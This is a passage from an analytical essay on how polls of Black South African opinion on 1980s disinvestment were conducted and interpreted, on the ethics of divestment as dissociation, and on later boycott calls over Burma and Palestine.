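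Opponents of disinvestment quoted one poll that did not measure whether people wanted it. The Human Sciences Research Council, a state-funded body, asked 1,500 Black adults in the industrial region around Johannesburg and Pretoria who would suffer most from disinvestment. More than 60 per cent said Black people would, and 14 per cent said whites would. *Surveys canvass Black opinion*, a 1985 article in Clarion Call, a magazine sympathetic to Buthelezi, listed this poll among surveys in which an "overwhelming majority" opposed disinvestment. But many of Markinor's respondents expected to suffer and still wanted sanctions.

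Supporters were no more careful. In *Sanctions Now!*, a paper for a YMCA conference in Zimbabwe, Bnengu (1986) presented the 77 per cent as a vote by oppressed Black people for boycotts and sanctions, without mentioning that the poll covered only the towns.

### People who wanted conditions

Mark Orkin, who directed the South African research group Community Agency for Social Enquiry, surveyed 796 Black people in the cities in September 1985. He offered them a middle position between companies staying and leaving. About a quarter supported total disinvestment, about a quarter opposed disinvestment, and half favoured it on conditions. He published the results in a short book, *Disinvestment, the struggle, and the future* (Orkin, 1986).

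Orkin added the conditional group to the unconditional one and reported that 73 per cent favoured some form of disinvestment. An opponent could instead add the conditional group to those against and say that three quarters did not support total disinvestment. The two surveys would then seem to agree, because the same proportion had sided with Joseph the year before.

Neither sum is dishonest, but each groups people who gave a conditional yes with people who gave a different answer. Someone who wants a company to leave unless it meets certain demands does not want it to stay regardless of what it does, but would no longer want it to leave if it met them. Tutu's threat in January 1985 to call for sanctions was also conditional, and few people would describe him as an opponent of sanctions.

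Schlemmer's own figures contain a similar group. He counted the 32 per cent who wanted good wages, pensions and housing as supporters of continued investment, and concluded that total disinvestment had virtually no support. But these workers had accepted fewer jobs in return for better ones. Counting the 9 per cent who wanted the companies out, 41 per cent of the factory workers in his sample were willing to accept some material loss.

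Orkin's book reached Washington during the sanctions debate of 1986. Walter Allen, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, had found it in a Johannesburg bookshop in July. On 18 September he sent it to Representative George Crockett with a letter, now in the online library Avoice. He told Crockett that a lack of reliable first-hand information on Black opinion had hampered both sides, and called the book "even handed".

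### The names beside the options

Orkin repeated his survey in August and September 1987 with 800 people, this time including the countryside. The Mail & Guardian's *Blacks do back sanctions, warns survey* (1987) reports that 46 per cent of the whole sample wanted sanctions until the government lifted the state of emergency, freed political prisoners, unbanned political organisations and abandoned apartheid. Another 21 per cent wanted unconditional sanctions until the government surrendered power, and 26 per cent opposed sanctions.

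The interviewers told respondents which people and groups supported each position. They said the opponents of sanctions included President P. W. Botha and his government, the PFP (Helen Suzman's party), businessmen like Harry Oppenheimer, and homeland leaders like Buthelezi.

Schlemmer objected that this was no longer a question about sanctions, because it mixed sanctions with support for leaders and required respondents who opposed sanctions to associate themselves with the government. He was surprised that as many as 26 per cent had done so. Orkin replied that respondents needed to hear the policies and, as background, which important political groups supported each one.

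Schlemmer was surely right about the direction of the bias. A man who hated Botha but thought sanctions would put his brother out of work had to choose between the two feelings. Orkin's practice resembles ordinary politics, in which people who have not studied an issue follow parties they trust, and Schlemmer himself doubted that workers discussed disinvestment much. But if the respondents were following their leaders, the survey measured trust in those leaders more than agreement with the policy.

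Orkin also asked in the same survey which leaders people supported, which gives a rough check. Nationally, 24 per cent chose the ANC, 7 per cent the United Democratic Front, a coalition of anti-apartheid groups inside the country, and 6 per cent Tutu. Together they had 37 per cent, well short of the 67 per cent who backed sanctions, so loyalty to these leaders cannot explain all of the support. Dislike of Botha might explain some of the rest. On the other side, 11 per cent chose Buthelezi's Inkatha and 10 per cent the government, a total close to the 26 per cent who opposed sanctions. Orkin could have settled the matter by leaving the names out for half of the respondents and comparing the answers.

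The names cannot explain the change since 1985, because he used them then too. In the metropolitan areas, opposition fell from about a quarter to 14 per cent in two years, while support for unconditional measures rose from 24 to 29 per cent. The comparison is not exact, because the earlier question was about disinvestment and the later one about sanctions, but it suggests that opinion in the cities was still hardening after the unrest of 1985.

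### What happened when Orkin mentioned jobs

Orkin also added a question to the 1987 survey, asking whether people would still support sanctions if Black workers lost jobs as a result.

| Before the question about jobs | Share | After it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions without conditions | 21% | Sanctions whatever the job losses | 14% |
| Sanctions until the government met certain demands | 46% | Sanctions if some, but not many, lost jobs | 26% |
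| Against sanctions | 26% | No job losses acceptable | 60% |
| No position reported | 7% | | |

In the first column, 67 per cent (536 of the 800 people) supported sanctions. In the second, 14 per cent (112) accepted any number of job losses, 26 per cent (208) accepted some, and the remaining 480 accepted none.

Many of these 480 had never supported sanctions. If they included all 264 people who had opposed sanctions or taken no reported position, the other 216 must have supported sanctions at first and withdrawn their support when job losses were mentioned. Those 216 were about 40 per cent of the original supporters. The remaining 60 per cent, 320 people, still wanted sanctions even if at least some jobs were lost. These figures are estimates, because the newspaper did not report how individuals' answers changed between the two questions. They are probably close, since few people who first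 opposed sanctions would have started to support them on hearing that jobs would be lost.

Both camps could therefore quote Orkin accurately. The Weekly Mail, which first published the report, ran a headline saying that Black people did back sanctions, as 67 per cent of respondents had. The 1988 opinion article, written for American readers, stated that more than 60 per cent opposed sanctions if these would lead to job losses. The Weekly Mail's figure was exactly 60, so the article made a small error that hardly changes the argument. The article also omitted that two thirds of the same respondents had first supported sanctions.

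In 1988 John Kane-Berman of the South African Institute of Race Relations said that Black support for sanctions had shrunk from one in four to one in seven in two years. These fractions match the 24 per cent who wanted total disinvestment in 1985 and the 14 per cent who accepted unlimited job losses in 1987. If he used those figures, he compared city dwellers' answers before anyone mentioned unemployment with answers from the whole country afterwards, and treated the difference as a change of opinion. Unconditional support in the cities had grown.

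The Investor Responsibility Research Center (IRRC), the American research group that had studied departing companies, tried to reconcile the polls. In July 1986 it published a review by Meg Voorhes, which the political scientist Richard Brody (1986) cites in *Black South African Opinion on Disinvestment*. By then three polls by separate organisations had put support for disinvestment among urban Black people at about 25 per cent. In 1988 the IRRC reviewed newer polls, including Orkin's, alongside its own interviews, and concluded that most Africans did not favour sanctions "if those measures will also increase black unemployment".

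That condition is the most important part of the sentence. *What will Kennedy say now?*, a report on the review in Clarion Call, left it out of a headline that said most Black people were "not in favour of sanctions". The article printed the condition further down, along with the IRRC's observation that many more might support sanctions if they believed no jobs would be lost.

The IRRC also estimated the "hard-core minority" for sanctions at all costs at between 14 and 26 per cent. The lower figure is evidently Orkin's, and it again leaves out the middle group, the 26 per cent of his respondents who accepted some job losses. Including them, 40 per cent were willing to accept at least some job losses.

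### Factory workers, miners and everyone else

Surveys of people who already had industrial jobs tended to find the most opposition. Schlemmer's 1984 sample consisted of production workers. In a later survey of Black coal miners for the Deutsche Afrika Stiftung, a West German foundation, 70 per cent rejected sanctions. By then, the American ban on coal imports already threatened these miners' jobs.

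Schlemmer denied that his sample made much difference. Soweto, the large Black township outside Johannesburg, had a reputation for radicalism, but the 146 workers he interviewed there gave almost the same answers as the rest. He conceded that white-collar workers and students in Soweto might be keener on disinvestment, but said this would be the view of a very small middle class.

A survey in Durban found nearly the reverse. *A Comparative Study of Attitudes of Urban Black Communities in Selected Areas*, a master's dissertation (Naidoo, 1988), reports interviews with 360 people, half of them African and the rest Indian or "coloured". About 51 per cent of skilled and unskilled workers agreed that disinvestment was an important way to overcome racial discrimination, but only 31 per cent of professionals did. Slightly more of the unemployed disagreed than agreed, contrary to Suzman's view that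 people without jobs supported sanctions because they had nothing to lose. The occupational groups were small and mixed the three populations, so the result does not overturn Schlemmer's, but it is evidence against the idea that only well-off people favoured disinvestment.

Among Naidoo's African respondents, 48 per cent agreed that disinvestment was an important means of overcoming discrimination and 36 per cent disagreed. Naidoo compared the figure for all three groups, 45.55 per cent, with Schlemmer's 9 and Orkin's 24 and saw a hardening of attitudes towards total disinvestment. The comparison does not work, because people could agree with the statement without wanting every company to leave. Only 34 per cent of the Africans agreed that the long-run effects of disinvestment would be positive.

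Support was also higher in the big cities. In Orkin's second survey, 81 per cent of people in metropolitan areas supported sanctions, compared with 67 per cent nationally. Rural people made up 59 per cent of the sample and people in small towns 14 per cent, so support outside the metropolitan areas must have been about 62 per cent. This was still a majority, but a poll confined to the cities, like Markinor's or Orkin's first, would have overstated national support.

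Black leaders, the people who issued public appeals, seem to have judged American companies by different standards than workers did. In 1985 Robyn Sealey, a sociologist and business consultant, surveyed 80 Black activists, union officials, managers, clergymen and other leading figures in Johannesburg. Only 35 per cent thought American companies better than South African ones on "social responsibility". Schlemmer's factory workers had answered different questions, but 74 per cent of them said that American companies paid Black staff more than South African companies did, and 60 per cent said that American companies were more willing to deal with Black unions.

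### Whether fear distorted the answers

In April 1985 Malcolm Rifkind, a British Foreign Office minister, cited Schlemmer's 75 per cent in a written answer to Parliament, but added that such polls called for some caution in South African conditions. He described Black opinion as "sharply divided" (Hansard, 1985). He did not say which conditions he meant, but an obvious one was that respondents could not be sure who would see their answers.

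Fear of the police would have led people to hide support for sanctions, so the true figures could be higher than the reported ones. The IRRC doubted that this fear had much effect, because the state seemed more concerned with silencing public figures who could mobilise a campaign than with ordinary people. The surveys give better grounds for doubt. Schlemmer's workers were prepared to express support for banned organisations, and over a third said they would join a mass political strike. Workers willing to say such things to an interviewer had little reason to lie when asked about Samuel and Joseph. In 1987, when encouraging sanctions could bring ten years in prison, two thirds of Orkin's respondents still told an interviewer that they supported sanctions.

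The 1988 opinion article suggested ignoring what people said and watching what they did. Its author argued that Black workers could have cut off foreign trade themselves by staying away from the mines, harbours and railways, but that they instead "vote with their feet by arriving daily for work". No union had called a strike to demand divestiture, though some workers had gone on strike for fear of losing out when foreign companies left.

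A man who goes to work shows that he needs his wages, but he may still want a foreign government to ban loans to Pretoria, which would not immediately cut his pay. Strikes over the terms of a company's departure also fit COSATU's demand that companies negotiate before leaving. The absence of strikes for divestiture is consistent with Orkin's finding that few people would accept unlimited losses, but adds little to that finding.

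### Heeding the workers

Schlemmer concluded from his survey that campaigners abroad should heed Black workers' preferences, because they said they were acting on those workers' behalf. He admitted that the workers took a short-run and material view, but he denied that they were a crushed proletariat in need of rescue by "liberated minds abroad". They had firm political opinions, and many supported the organisations calling for disinvestment, but they distinguished between their politics and their livelihoods.

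He expected activists to reply that putting short-term survival first had crippled the liberation struggle. He thought only well-educated, middle-class people whose own survival was not at issue could say this. Liberation without working-class support would be one more thing imposed on Black people. Disinvestment might have other merits, but its supporters could not claim to be campaigning on behalf of the rank and file.

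This is a stronger paternalism objection than Thatcher's, because Schlemmer had asked the people concerned. It is also a problem for anyone who relied on the ANC's appeals, since the workers he surveyed could support the ANC but reject its policy on investment.

He discounted the middle class because it was too small to represent ordinary Black people, but employed factory workers did not represent all of them either. He had not interviewed the unemployed or the rural poor, who were also part of the rank and file. His argument also commits him to whatever workers later preferred. When he accepted that urban Black opinion had swung towards sanctions in 1985, he gave campaigners a reason to say that they were now following it.

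Orkin's 1987 figures help to show how much consent, as distinct from testimony or direction, campaigners could claim from the appeals. Biko had said that Black people were "perfectly willing to suffer the consequences". Only 14 per cent of respondents were willing if the consequences were unlimited job losses. Forty per cent were willing if the losses were modest, perhaps enough to count as the "substantial portions" of the population whose consent the American Catholic bishops thought relevant. About a quarter of respondents, the 216 who apparently withdrew their support when job losses were mentioned, wanted sanctions only if no jobs were lost. A ban on landing rights for South African Airways might have come close to meeting that condition, but comprehensive sanctions could not have.

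Orkin thought his results explained why unions and churches called for comprehensive sanctions. People wanted more pressure and worried more about unemployment, so their leaders asked for the greatest possible impact, hoping the hardship would be short. The IRRC similarly reported that many COSATU members would have liked to see "one decisive blow". This was a reasonable strategy, but the 60 per cent had not agreed to it. Nobody knew how soon apartheid would end, and they might have answered differently if Orkin had been able to tell them.

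He also asked about job losses among Black people in general, not whether respondents would give up their own jobs, and most of the sample lived in the countryside. A farmer's widow could accept the closure of a car plant in Port Elizabeth without ever having worked in one, although she would lose income if her son worked there and sent money home. Some of the 14 per cent may have been willing to bear the losses themselves, and others may only have accepted that other people would.

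## The view that divestment needed no appeal

Most respondents to Orkin's 1987 survey would accept no job losses, so a trustee who wanted Black South Africans' agreement before selling shares could take no reassurance from it. Some supporters of divestment thought that trustees needed no such agreement, because an investor who profited from apartheid would have had reason to stop profiting from it even if Lutuli, Tutu and the unions had never asked.

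Suppose a man learns that the money his brother sends him every month is stolen from the brother's lodgers. He doesn't need the lodgers' permission to refuse the next payment, only to keep taking the money. A university that drew dividends from companies in South Africa was arguably in the same position, so its trustees had more need of permission to keep their shares than to sell them.

### Condemnation and dissociation

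In November 1984 a committee of Columbia University's senate gave this kind of reason for limiting the university's investments. In its *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Investments*, the committee wrote that operating a business in South Africa was immoral to the extent that it helped to maintain apartheid, and that a university that invested in such a business was "not immune from the taint". The committee did not think selling shares would do much to end apartheid, but called it a symbolic yet powerful gesture, "an act of condemnation and dissociation".

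Half of the twelve members of Harvard's shareholder advisory committee argued along similar lines that year. In the *ACSR Statement*, they described apartheid as an offence against the truth that all people are created equal, and said that American firms in strategic industries helped to sustain it. They did not expect Harvard's sale alone to end apartheid either. If people insisted on results from every act of conscience, they asked, who would write to a senator? "We must do what we believe is right," they concluded, and hope that it contributed to eventual success (The Harvard Crimson).

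In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Hill asked whether such gestures are worth making when they will not move the wrongdoers, may be risky for the protester, and may do other people as much harm as good. Critics find protest foolish in these cases and suspect the protester of wanting to be, or to appear, morally "pure". Hill noted that these critics were judging acts by their probable consequences. Dissociation offers a different reason to act, because someone can stop being party to a wrong even if the wrong continues.

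In 1978, Harvard's governing board judged divestment by its consequences, calling it "an ineffective means of pursuing ethical ends", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Banking on Change*. That year a student activist, Daniel Rabinovitz, complained that the advisory committee's proposals neither ended Harvard's complicity in apartheid nor helped to destroy apartheid (The Harvard Crimson's *Out of Africa*). The board could answer his second complaint, since it thought selling shares would not destroy apartheid, but even an ineffective sale could have ended Harvard's complicity.

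The argument from dissociation runs as follows.

1. An investor in a company that operates under apartheid supports apartheid and shares in the profits made from it.
2. Someone who is party to a serious wrong has strong reason to stop.
3. Nobody needs the victims' permission to stop being party to a wrong against them.
4. Therefore an investor may sell its shares whether or not Black South Africans have asked it to.

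This argument avoids the paternalism objection because the investor is acting to end its own part in a wrong. The investor does not claim to know what is best for Black workers, so it does not need to show that they agree.

The first premise is easier to defend for some companies than for others. Columbia's committee pointed out that a South African law, the Key Points Act, required certain industries to operate under military control during national disturbances. A shareholder in one of them was helping to finance a business that might have to serve the army. What a company making breakfast cereal contributed to apartheid is less clear, beyond its taxes and the respectability of its name, but it could still profit from laws that kept Black wages low. In 1977 the American ambassador, William Bowdler, reported a change in Black attitudes, especially among young people in the towns. In a telegram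 quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *The Corporation's South Africa Investment Decision*, he said that subsidised meals and small raises did not settle whether foreign firms were colluding with apartheid and trying to profit from it.

Critics could also say that a shareholder with a tiny fraction of Ford has almost no control over what Ford does. *Whitey's Olympics* (2002), a conference paper on discrimination in sport, reports the philosopher Howard McGary's view that members of a group can be morally liable for a practice they know about, or should know about, if they fail to dissociate themselves from it. On this account, liability does not depend on control. A shareholder is a member of Ford only in a weak sense, but can sell shares more easily than a citizen can leave a country.

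Columbia's trustees accepted in 1983 that buying the shares involved some evil, but thought the good the companies did for at least some non-white South Africans outweighed it. Someone can accept that the companies did good and still think it wrong to profit from apartheid. If the brother charged his lodgers less rent, he would still be stealing from them. The trustees' position is stronger if the workers wanted the factories, as most of those Schlemmer interviewed in 1984 did. Their support weakens the charge that the investor was wronging them, but they could not excuse the investor's part in a system that also wronged people without factory jobs.

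### A puzzle about selling

In 1987 the philosopher Steven Cahn pointed out a difficulty for anyone who sells shares on these grounds. David Gordon and James Sadowsky set out his argument in *Morally Principled Divestiture?* (2012). If it is immoral to own the shares, and immoral to entangle someone else in an immoral act, then selling them is immoral too, because somebody has to buy them. Gordon and Sadowsky considered two published attempts to solve the problem and thought both failed.

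The second step looks too strong. A buyer who knows what the company does makes his own choice, and the seller has not tricked or pressured him into it. But the puzzle shows that selling is an imperfect way to renounce a profit. The price of a share reflects the dividends that buyers expect it to pay. Someone who sells a share for $50 gives up its future dividends, including any from South Africa, but receives $50 in exchange. To give up the profit from apartheid entirely, the university would also have to give away part of the sale price.

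A university can avoid Cahn's puzzle by never buying such shares. Columbia had temporarily stopped buying them in May 1984, and the committee wanted to make the pause a continuing policy. It thought its recommendations might lead to total divestment if the South African government kept answering legitimate demands with violence. It also admitted that the university could not break every tie, since that would rule out any company that traded with South Africa. Dissociation is therefore a matter of degree, and an investor has to decide which ties matter most.

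### Clean hands at the victims' expense

A prison doctor discovers that the guards beat the prisoners, and she resigns because she will not work for such a place, which leaves the prisoners without a doctor. She was entitled to resign without their permission. But if she never considered who would treat them, they could fairly complain that she cared more about her conscience than about their injuries.

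Buthelezi made a similar complaint in the *Wall Street Journal*, where he called withdrawal an American luxury that showed "callous disregard for ordinary people", the Africa News Service reported. The dissociation argument does not resolve this complaint, because an investor that says it is acting for its own reasons admits that it is not acting for the workers' sake, and its decision may still harm them.

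The charge is more damaging when the investor's sacrifice is small. The six Harvard members expected a careful sale to cost the university far less than a 1978 estimate had suggested. They proposed allowing seven years, what they said was the average length of a business cycle, so that Harvard could avoid nearly all the one-time costs. Robert Zevin, who managed portfolios free of South African holdings for a Boston trust company, said that some of them had outperformed his unrestricted ones. He joked that he was disappointed to find that "the moral act of divestment turns out to be a free ride" (Africa News Service).

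Divestment could be right even if it cost a university little, and losing money on purpose would not have helped anyone in Port Elizabeth. Buthelezi's complaint depends on whether divestment harmed the workers. The doctor's patients certainly lose their doctor, but it is much less certain that anyone in South Africa lost a job when Columbia sold its shares.

### Share prices during the boycott

*The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) looked for signs that the campaign had hurt companies. It studied how markets responded to announcements of pressure from legislators and shareholders, and to companies' announcements that they were leaving South Africa. If investors had expected the pressure or the withdrawals to cost companies money, those companies' shares should have fallen when the news came out.

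The researchers found little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. They attributed this to how little business the companies did there. This is plausible, because American companies in South Africa had an average of less than $7 million in assets there, although a few large ones had much more. They also found weak evidence that institutions such as pension funds held more of a company's shares after it left South Africa.

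Small effects are hard to detect in share prices. If a company lost the 1 per cent of its profits that it earned in South Africa, its value should fall by about 1 per cent, and many shares move that much on an ordinary day. Researchers can detect smaller effects by averaging across many companies, but some are too small to find even then. The study is good evidence that the companies did not suffer large losses, but weaker evidence that they lost nothing.

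One fund's sale was therefore very unlikely to put anyone out of work through the share price. By 1985 more than 40 American colleges and universities had sold a total of $175 million in shares, and state and city governments had withdrawn $1.3 billion from banks and companies, according to the Africa News Service. Other investors bought the shares without demanding a noticeably lower price. Trustees who sold quietly did so little harm that they hardly needed anyone to authorise it, but they also did little to help. In *South African Divestment*, the investment analysts Ennis and Parkhill (1986) doubted that divestment would materially affect South African policies or benefit Black South Africans.

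But share prices only measure the effect on shareholders, and workers can lose when shareholders do not. If Ford cancels a new plant in South Africa and builds it in Brazil for nearly the same profit, its shares may not move, yet South Africa has lost the plant. John Chettle, who directed the South Africa Foundation and strongly opposed divestment, said in the *Financial Mail* in February 1985 that the campaign had prevented "billions of dollars of new U.S. investment". He had no wish to flatter the campaigners, though he may have wanted to alarm business readers. His figure looks too high for factories alone, given how little American companies had already invested in South Africa.

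The same caution applies to what Welch said about sanctions in a 2014 lecture. The Daily Bruin (2014), a student newspaper in Los Angeles, reported his finding that the Johannesburg Stock Exchange showed no statistically significant change after Congress passed its sanctions law in 1986. He concluded that even an embargo "still seemed to have zero effect economically". Stock prices cannot establish a claim that broad. When the pineapple cannery near East London closed, its workers lost their jobs, but the closure gave investors in Johannesburg little reason to sell their shares in gold mines.

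Some campaigners thought share prices did not matter. *Why fossil fuel divestment is so important for UCT and South Africa* quotes the writer of a book on South African divestment, who agrees that it had no effect on share prices. He calls this "totally irrelevant" and argues that the movement worked by changing public debate. Joshua Nessen, who coordinated student protests for the American Committee on Africa, said in 1985 that the real goal was to affect "the investment climate", and he quoted Chettle to show that divestment was working.

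If Nessen was right, trustees who sold their shares as part of a public campaign could not rely on dissociation alone, because they were trying to reduce investment in South Africa, which could leave some Black workers without jobs. The six members at Harvard were partly in this position, because they hoped others would follow Harvard's example.

### How far the argument reaches

An investor that wanted to avoid complicity could begin with the dealings that supported apartheid most directly. In 1978 Columbia's trustees decided to sell their holdings in banks that lent to the South African government, and they had done so by 1984. In May 1985 a coalition of Protestant and Catholic investors asked 12 companies, including Ford, IBM and Mobil, to stop all sales to the government. A company that agreed could keep paying its workers, and few Black South Africans would lose their wages because the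 police had to buy computers elsewhere. An investor therefore had little need for a call for sanctions from Black South Africans before making this request.

If a company closes its operations, the workers lose their jobs directly. Like the doctor, its directors can decide to stop taking part in apartheid, but they also have obligations to people who have come to depend on them. In early 1985 Ford announced that it was closing one of its plants near Port Elizabeth, and the local Black union, worried about jobs, asked for an urgent meeting with management. Ford could ask its own workers what they wanted at that meeting, and a public appeal from Tutu would have been a poor substitute. A pension fund in New York could not easily consult those workers.

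Governments can justify some sanctions with the dissociation argument. A country may refuse to sell weapons to an oppressive police force, or ban the sale of goods made with forced labour, because it does not want to take part in those wrongs. It cannot easily justify comprehensive sanctions this way, because they also stop trade that has little connection with apartheid, even when the citizens involved see nothing wrong with that trade. Comprehensive sanctions are meant to damage the whole economy until the government gives way. Anyone who proposes this needs evidence that it will work, and good reason to think that many of the people who will suffer accept the risk.

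Outsiders therefore need a call more the more harm a measure is likely to do, and the further it aims beyond ending their own part in the wrong. A university can stop buying shares without asking anyone in South Africa, but a government considering a total trade ban should want clear support from organisations whose members would lose their jobs.

### What remains for a call to decide

Even an investor that needs no permission to sell has choices to make, and the people affected may know more about those choices than it does. Columbia, for example, had promised to consider supporting shareholder resolutions against further expansion in South Africa, and it could vote on them only while it owned the shares. If a union such as FOSATU had asked a university to keep its shares for another year and vote with the workers, the university would have had good reason to agree. Refusing in order to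 be rid of the shares sooner would have given Buthelezi's complaint some merit.

A call could also affect the timing of divestment. Harvard's six members chose seven years because it suited the university's finances. Workers negotiating with a company might have preferred an immediate public sale, or a threat to sell if the talks failed.

Dissociation is least helpful in deciding when to end divestment. When Mandela asked for an end to economic sanctions, Africans had still not voted for Parliament. A fund that had sold its shares only to avoid profiting from white rule still had that reason not to buy them back, although Mandela's request gave it a reason to do so.

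## Appeals from the affected in later campaigns over Burma, Palestine and climate

Mandela had not yet won a national election when he asked for an end to economic sanctions in 1993. Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader of Burma's opposition, had a stronger claim to speak for her country, because her party had won an election before she asked for sanctions. The Palestinians who called for a boycott of Israel in 2005 had not been elected, but 171 organisations signed their appeal. Tutu was the only signatory of his 2014 call for a boycott over climate change.

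### Burma's elected opposition

In 1990 the generals who ruled Burma, which they had renamed Myanmar, allowed a parliamentary election. Pro-democracy parties won more than 80 per cent of the seats, according to the US State Department's human rights report *Burma* (2005). Most of those seats went to Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy (NLD). The generals refused to recognise the result and kept her under house arrest until 1995.

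Aung San Suu Kyi at first thought that some foreign investment and tourism would help to weaken the army's control. By March 1996 she had changed her mind and was asking British tourists to stay away (The Independent, 1996). When Clinton banned new American investment (*Statement on Investment Sanctions Against Burma*, 1997), she praised the decision and said it was timely because repression was getting worse (The Irish Times, *Suu Kyi praises US sanctions*).

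In March 1998 an editor from *Business Week* slipped past the security men around Aung San Suu Kyi's house to interview her. In the interview, which BurmaNet News (1998) reproduced, she said that investment enriched a small elite and led the generals to think that Western companies did not mind their abuses. She did want investment, but only "at the right time". She also denied that sanctions were making ordinary people suffer. The magazine reported that Levi Strauss, Pepsi-Cola and Motorola had heeded her plea and left Burma.

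Suu Kyi accused opponents of the boycott of paternalism. Some tour operators said that visitors helped democracy by bringing new ideas. "That's so patronising!" she replied in Burma Campaign UK's *Burma’s Aung San Suu Kyi criticises “patronising” and “racist” tour operators* (1999). She said that Burmese people knew what they wanted and that many had died for it.

The election gave that reply a force that Tutu's appeals lacked, because Burmese voters had chosen Suu Kyi's party, while Buthelezi could ask who had chosen Tutu. The US Congress' *Burmese Freedom and Democracy Act of 2003* (2003) cited the American policy of recognising the NLD as "the legitimate representative of the Burmese people".

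Still, the Burmese had not voted on sanctions. The American investment ban came seven years after the election, and Suu Kyi had favoured some investment in between. Elected leaders often decide questions that nobody raised during the campaign, but they usually have to face the voters again, and the generals prevented her from doing so. By 2003 no Burmese person under about 30 had voted in the election that gave her the mandate.

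Some of Aung San Suu Kyi's supporters disagreed with her about sanctions. Ma Thanegi, a former aide who had gone to prison like many other NLD members, said in 1998 that the economy was getting worse but the government would not fall. She thought responsible foreign companies could help change the country. Critics called her a turncoat, and the NLD's executive committee backed sanctions unanimously, according to its deputy chairman, Tin Oo. The Spectator's *Bad News for Burma?* presented Ma Thanegi's dissent as a sign that Burmese opinion was less united than Western opinion.

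### The garment workers

On 30 May 2003 a pro-government crowd attacked Suu Kyi and her supporters, killing some of them, and the army detained her again. Congress responded by banning all imports from Burma, more than 80 per cent of which were clothes.

Kudo (2005) estimated in *The Impact of United States Sanctions on the Myanmar Garment Industry* that the industry lost 70,000 to 80,000 jobs between its peak around 2001 and mid-2005, mainly because of the American sanctions. The State Department put the loss at 50,000 to 60,000 in a report reprinted in the Senate Finance Committee's *Approving the Renewal of Import Restrictions* (2004). The industry had begun to shrink before the import ban, partly because consumer boycotts had made brands such as Reebok wary of Burmese clothes.

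Kudo's team also interviewed 100 garment workers, 87 of them women. They earned about $20 a month, on average nearly 60 per cent of their household's income, and 27 of them sent money to family elsewhere. The team chose the workers with their employers' permission and from factories that were still open, so the results show what a wage was worth to a family but not how people managed after losing one. Among employers, small private Burmese firms suffered most. Foreign companies, including some in partnership with the army's holding company, ended up with a larger share of the industry.

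Tin Oo argued in 1998 that most Burmese people were farmers, whom sanctions did not affect. Kudo agreed that the import ban spared the majority, but the minority it hurt had not necessarily accepted their losses. Many garment workers were young, unmarried women, probably too young to have voted in 1990.

Suu Kyi's appeal is also hard to read as consent to hardship on behalf of ordinary Burmese people, because she said in 1998 that sanctions caused them none. Tutu and Biko, by contrast, said that Black people would accept the hardship. Suu Kyi's claim was plausible when the United States had banned only new investment. It stopped being plausible for garment workers after the import ban, but by then she was in detention and could not easily revise her view. The State Department relied instead on the "broad backing of Burmese democracy activists", many of whom lived abroad.

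Her party defended the sanctions again after her release in November 2010. In a review of their effects, the National League for Democracy (2011) conceded that the sanctions had hit the garment industry hardest. It said that garment exports had fallen by $400 million in 2003, but that wages made up only about 2.5 per cent of that loss and that big businesses and the privileged bore the main burden. Wages were such a small share because the workers earned so little. Even on the party's own figures, the lost wages came to $10 million, which at $20 a month was a year's pay for about 40,000 workers.

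The party added that sanctions resulted from decisions by the countries that imposed them and were "not the outcome of demands" by anyone in Burma. This was strictly true, since only Congress could pass an American law. But Suu Kyi had urged the United States to keep its sanctions, and the Associated Press (2011) wrote that the West had long taken its cues from her and her party. Crisis Group's *New tactics needed in Burma* (2011) went further and argued that the policy harmed the poor and persisted because she and the NLD supported it. A seamstress who had lost her job had nobody to hold responsible if Western governments justified the sanctions by citing Suu Kyi's request while her party attributed them to those governments.

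### Suu Kyi changes her position

In January 2011 an alliance of five parties representing ethnic minorities joined calls for an end to sanctions. The NLD said it would keep supporting sanctions on the generals and their associates but would review the trade sanctions to see whether they hurt the people (The Irrawaddy's *Keep targeted sanctions in place, says NLD* (2011)). AsiaNews (2011) reported that representatives of ethnic minorities in the new parliament also wanted the embargo lifted. These representatives had a newer mandate than the NLD, but it came from the 2010 election, which the NLD had boycotted and which produced assemblies dominated by the army and its party.

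Suu Kyi's position was unclear that winter. In a recorded address to business leaders at Davos, she asked for investment in technology and infrastructure, but her party's review, published on 8 February, implied that it was too early to lift sanctions. A Western government that wanted to follow the party's lead would have had to choose between the two. Asia Sentinel's *NLD in disarray* (2011) described the party as unable to decide what to ask for.

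Aung San Suu Kyi called for a further easing of sanctions in Washington in September 2012, according to USIP's *Burma/Myanmar Democracy Activist Daw Aung San Suu Kyi Calls for U.S. Support* (2012). She said the Burmese "must start taking responsibility for their own destiny" and should not depend on American sanctions to keep their movement going (The Irrawaddy). By September 2016 she was leading the government. A day after President Obama promised to lift the long-standing sanctions, she asked American businesses to invest, Time reported, because economic success could help persuade the army that democracy was the best way forward.

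Ma Thanegi had said something similar about foreign companies in 1998. Suu Kyi may still have been right to disagree with her then. The generals had since released Suu Kyi and allowed her party to take office, so she could reasonably think that the right time had come. As with Mandela's request in 1993, people who had supported sanctions only because she asked now had to stop. Those who wanted no part in the army's rule still had a reason to continue, because the army kept control of much of the state.

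The American law of 2003 made provision for a change in the call for sanctions by allowing the president to lift the import ban if a democratically elected Burmese government asked him to. This gave the Burmese some say over the sanctions, but only once the generals had given way. It gave none to a garment worker who wanted the ban to end because it was depriving her of a living.

Suu Kyi's authority also had limits after she took office. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, and two years later she defended Burma against a charge of genocide at the International Court of Justice. An investor who cited her invitation could not claim that the Rohingya had agreed to it. In February 2021 the army overthrew her government and detained her again, so economic growth had evidently not persuaded it to accept her government.

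### The Palestinian call of 2005

On 9 July 2005 Palestinian organisations called for boycott, divestment and sanctions (BDS) against Israel. They chose the first anniversary of an advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice found that Israel's wall in occupied territory was illegal. Badil's *Palestinian Civil Society Calls for Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions against Israel* (2005) gives the text. The signatories wrote that the South African struggle had inspired them, and asked for measures "similar to those applied to South Africa in the apartheid era". Outsiders should keep these up until Israel met three demands:

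- to end its "occupation and colonization of all Arab lands" and dismantle the wall
- to recognise the right of its Arab-Palestinian citizens to full equality
- to respect the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their homes, as set out in United Nations resolution 194.

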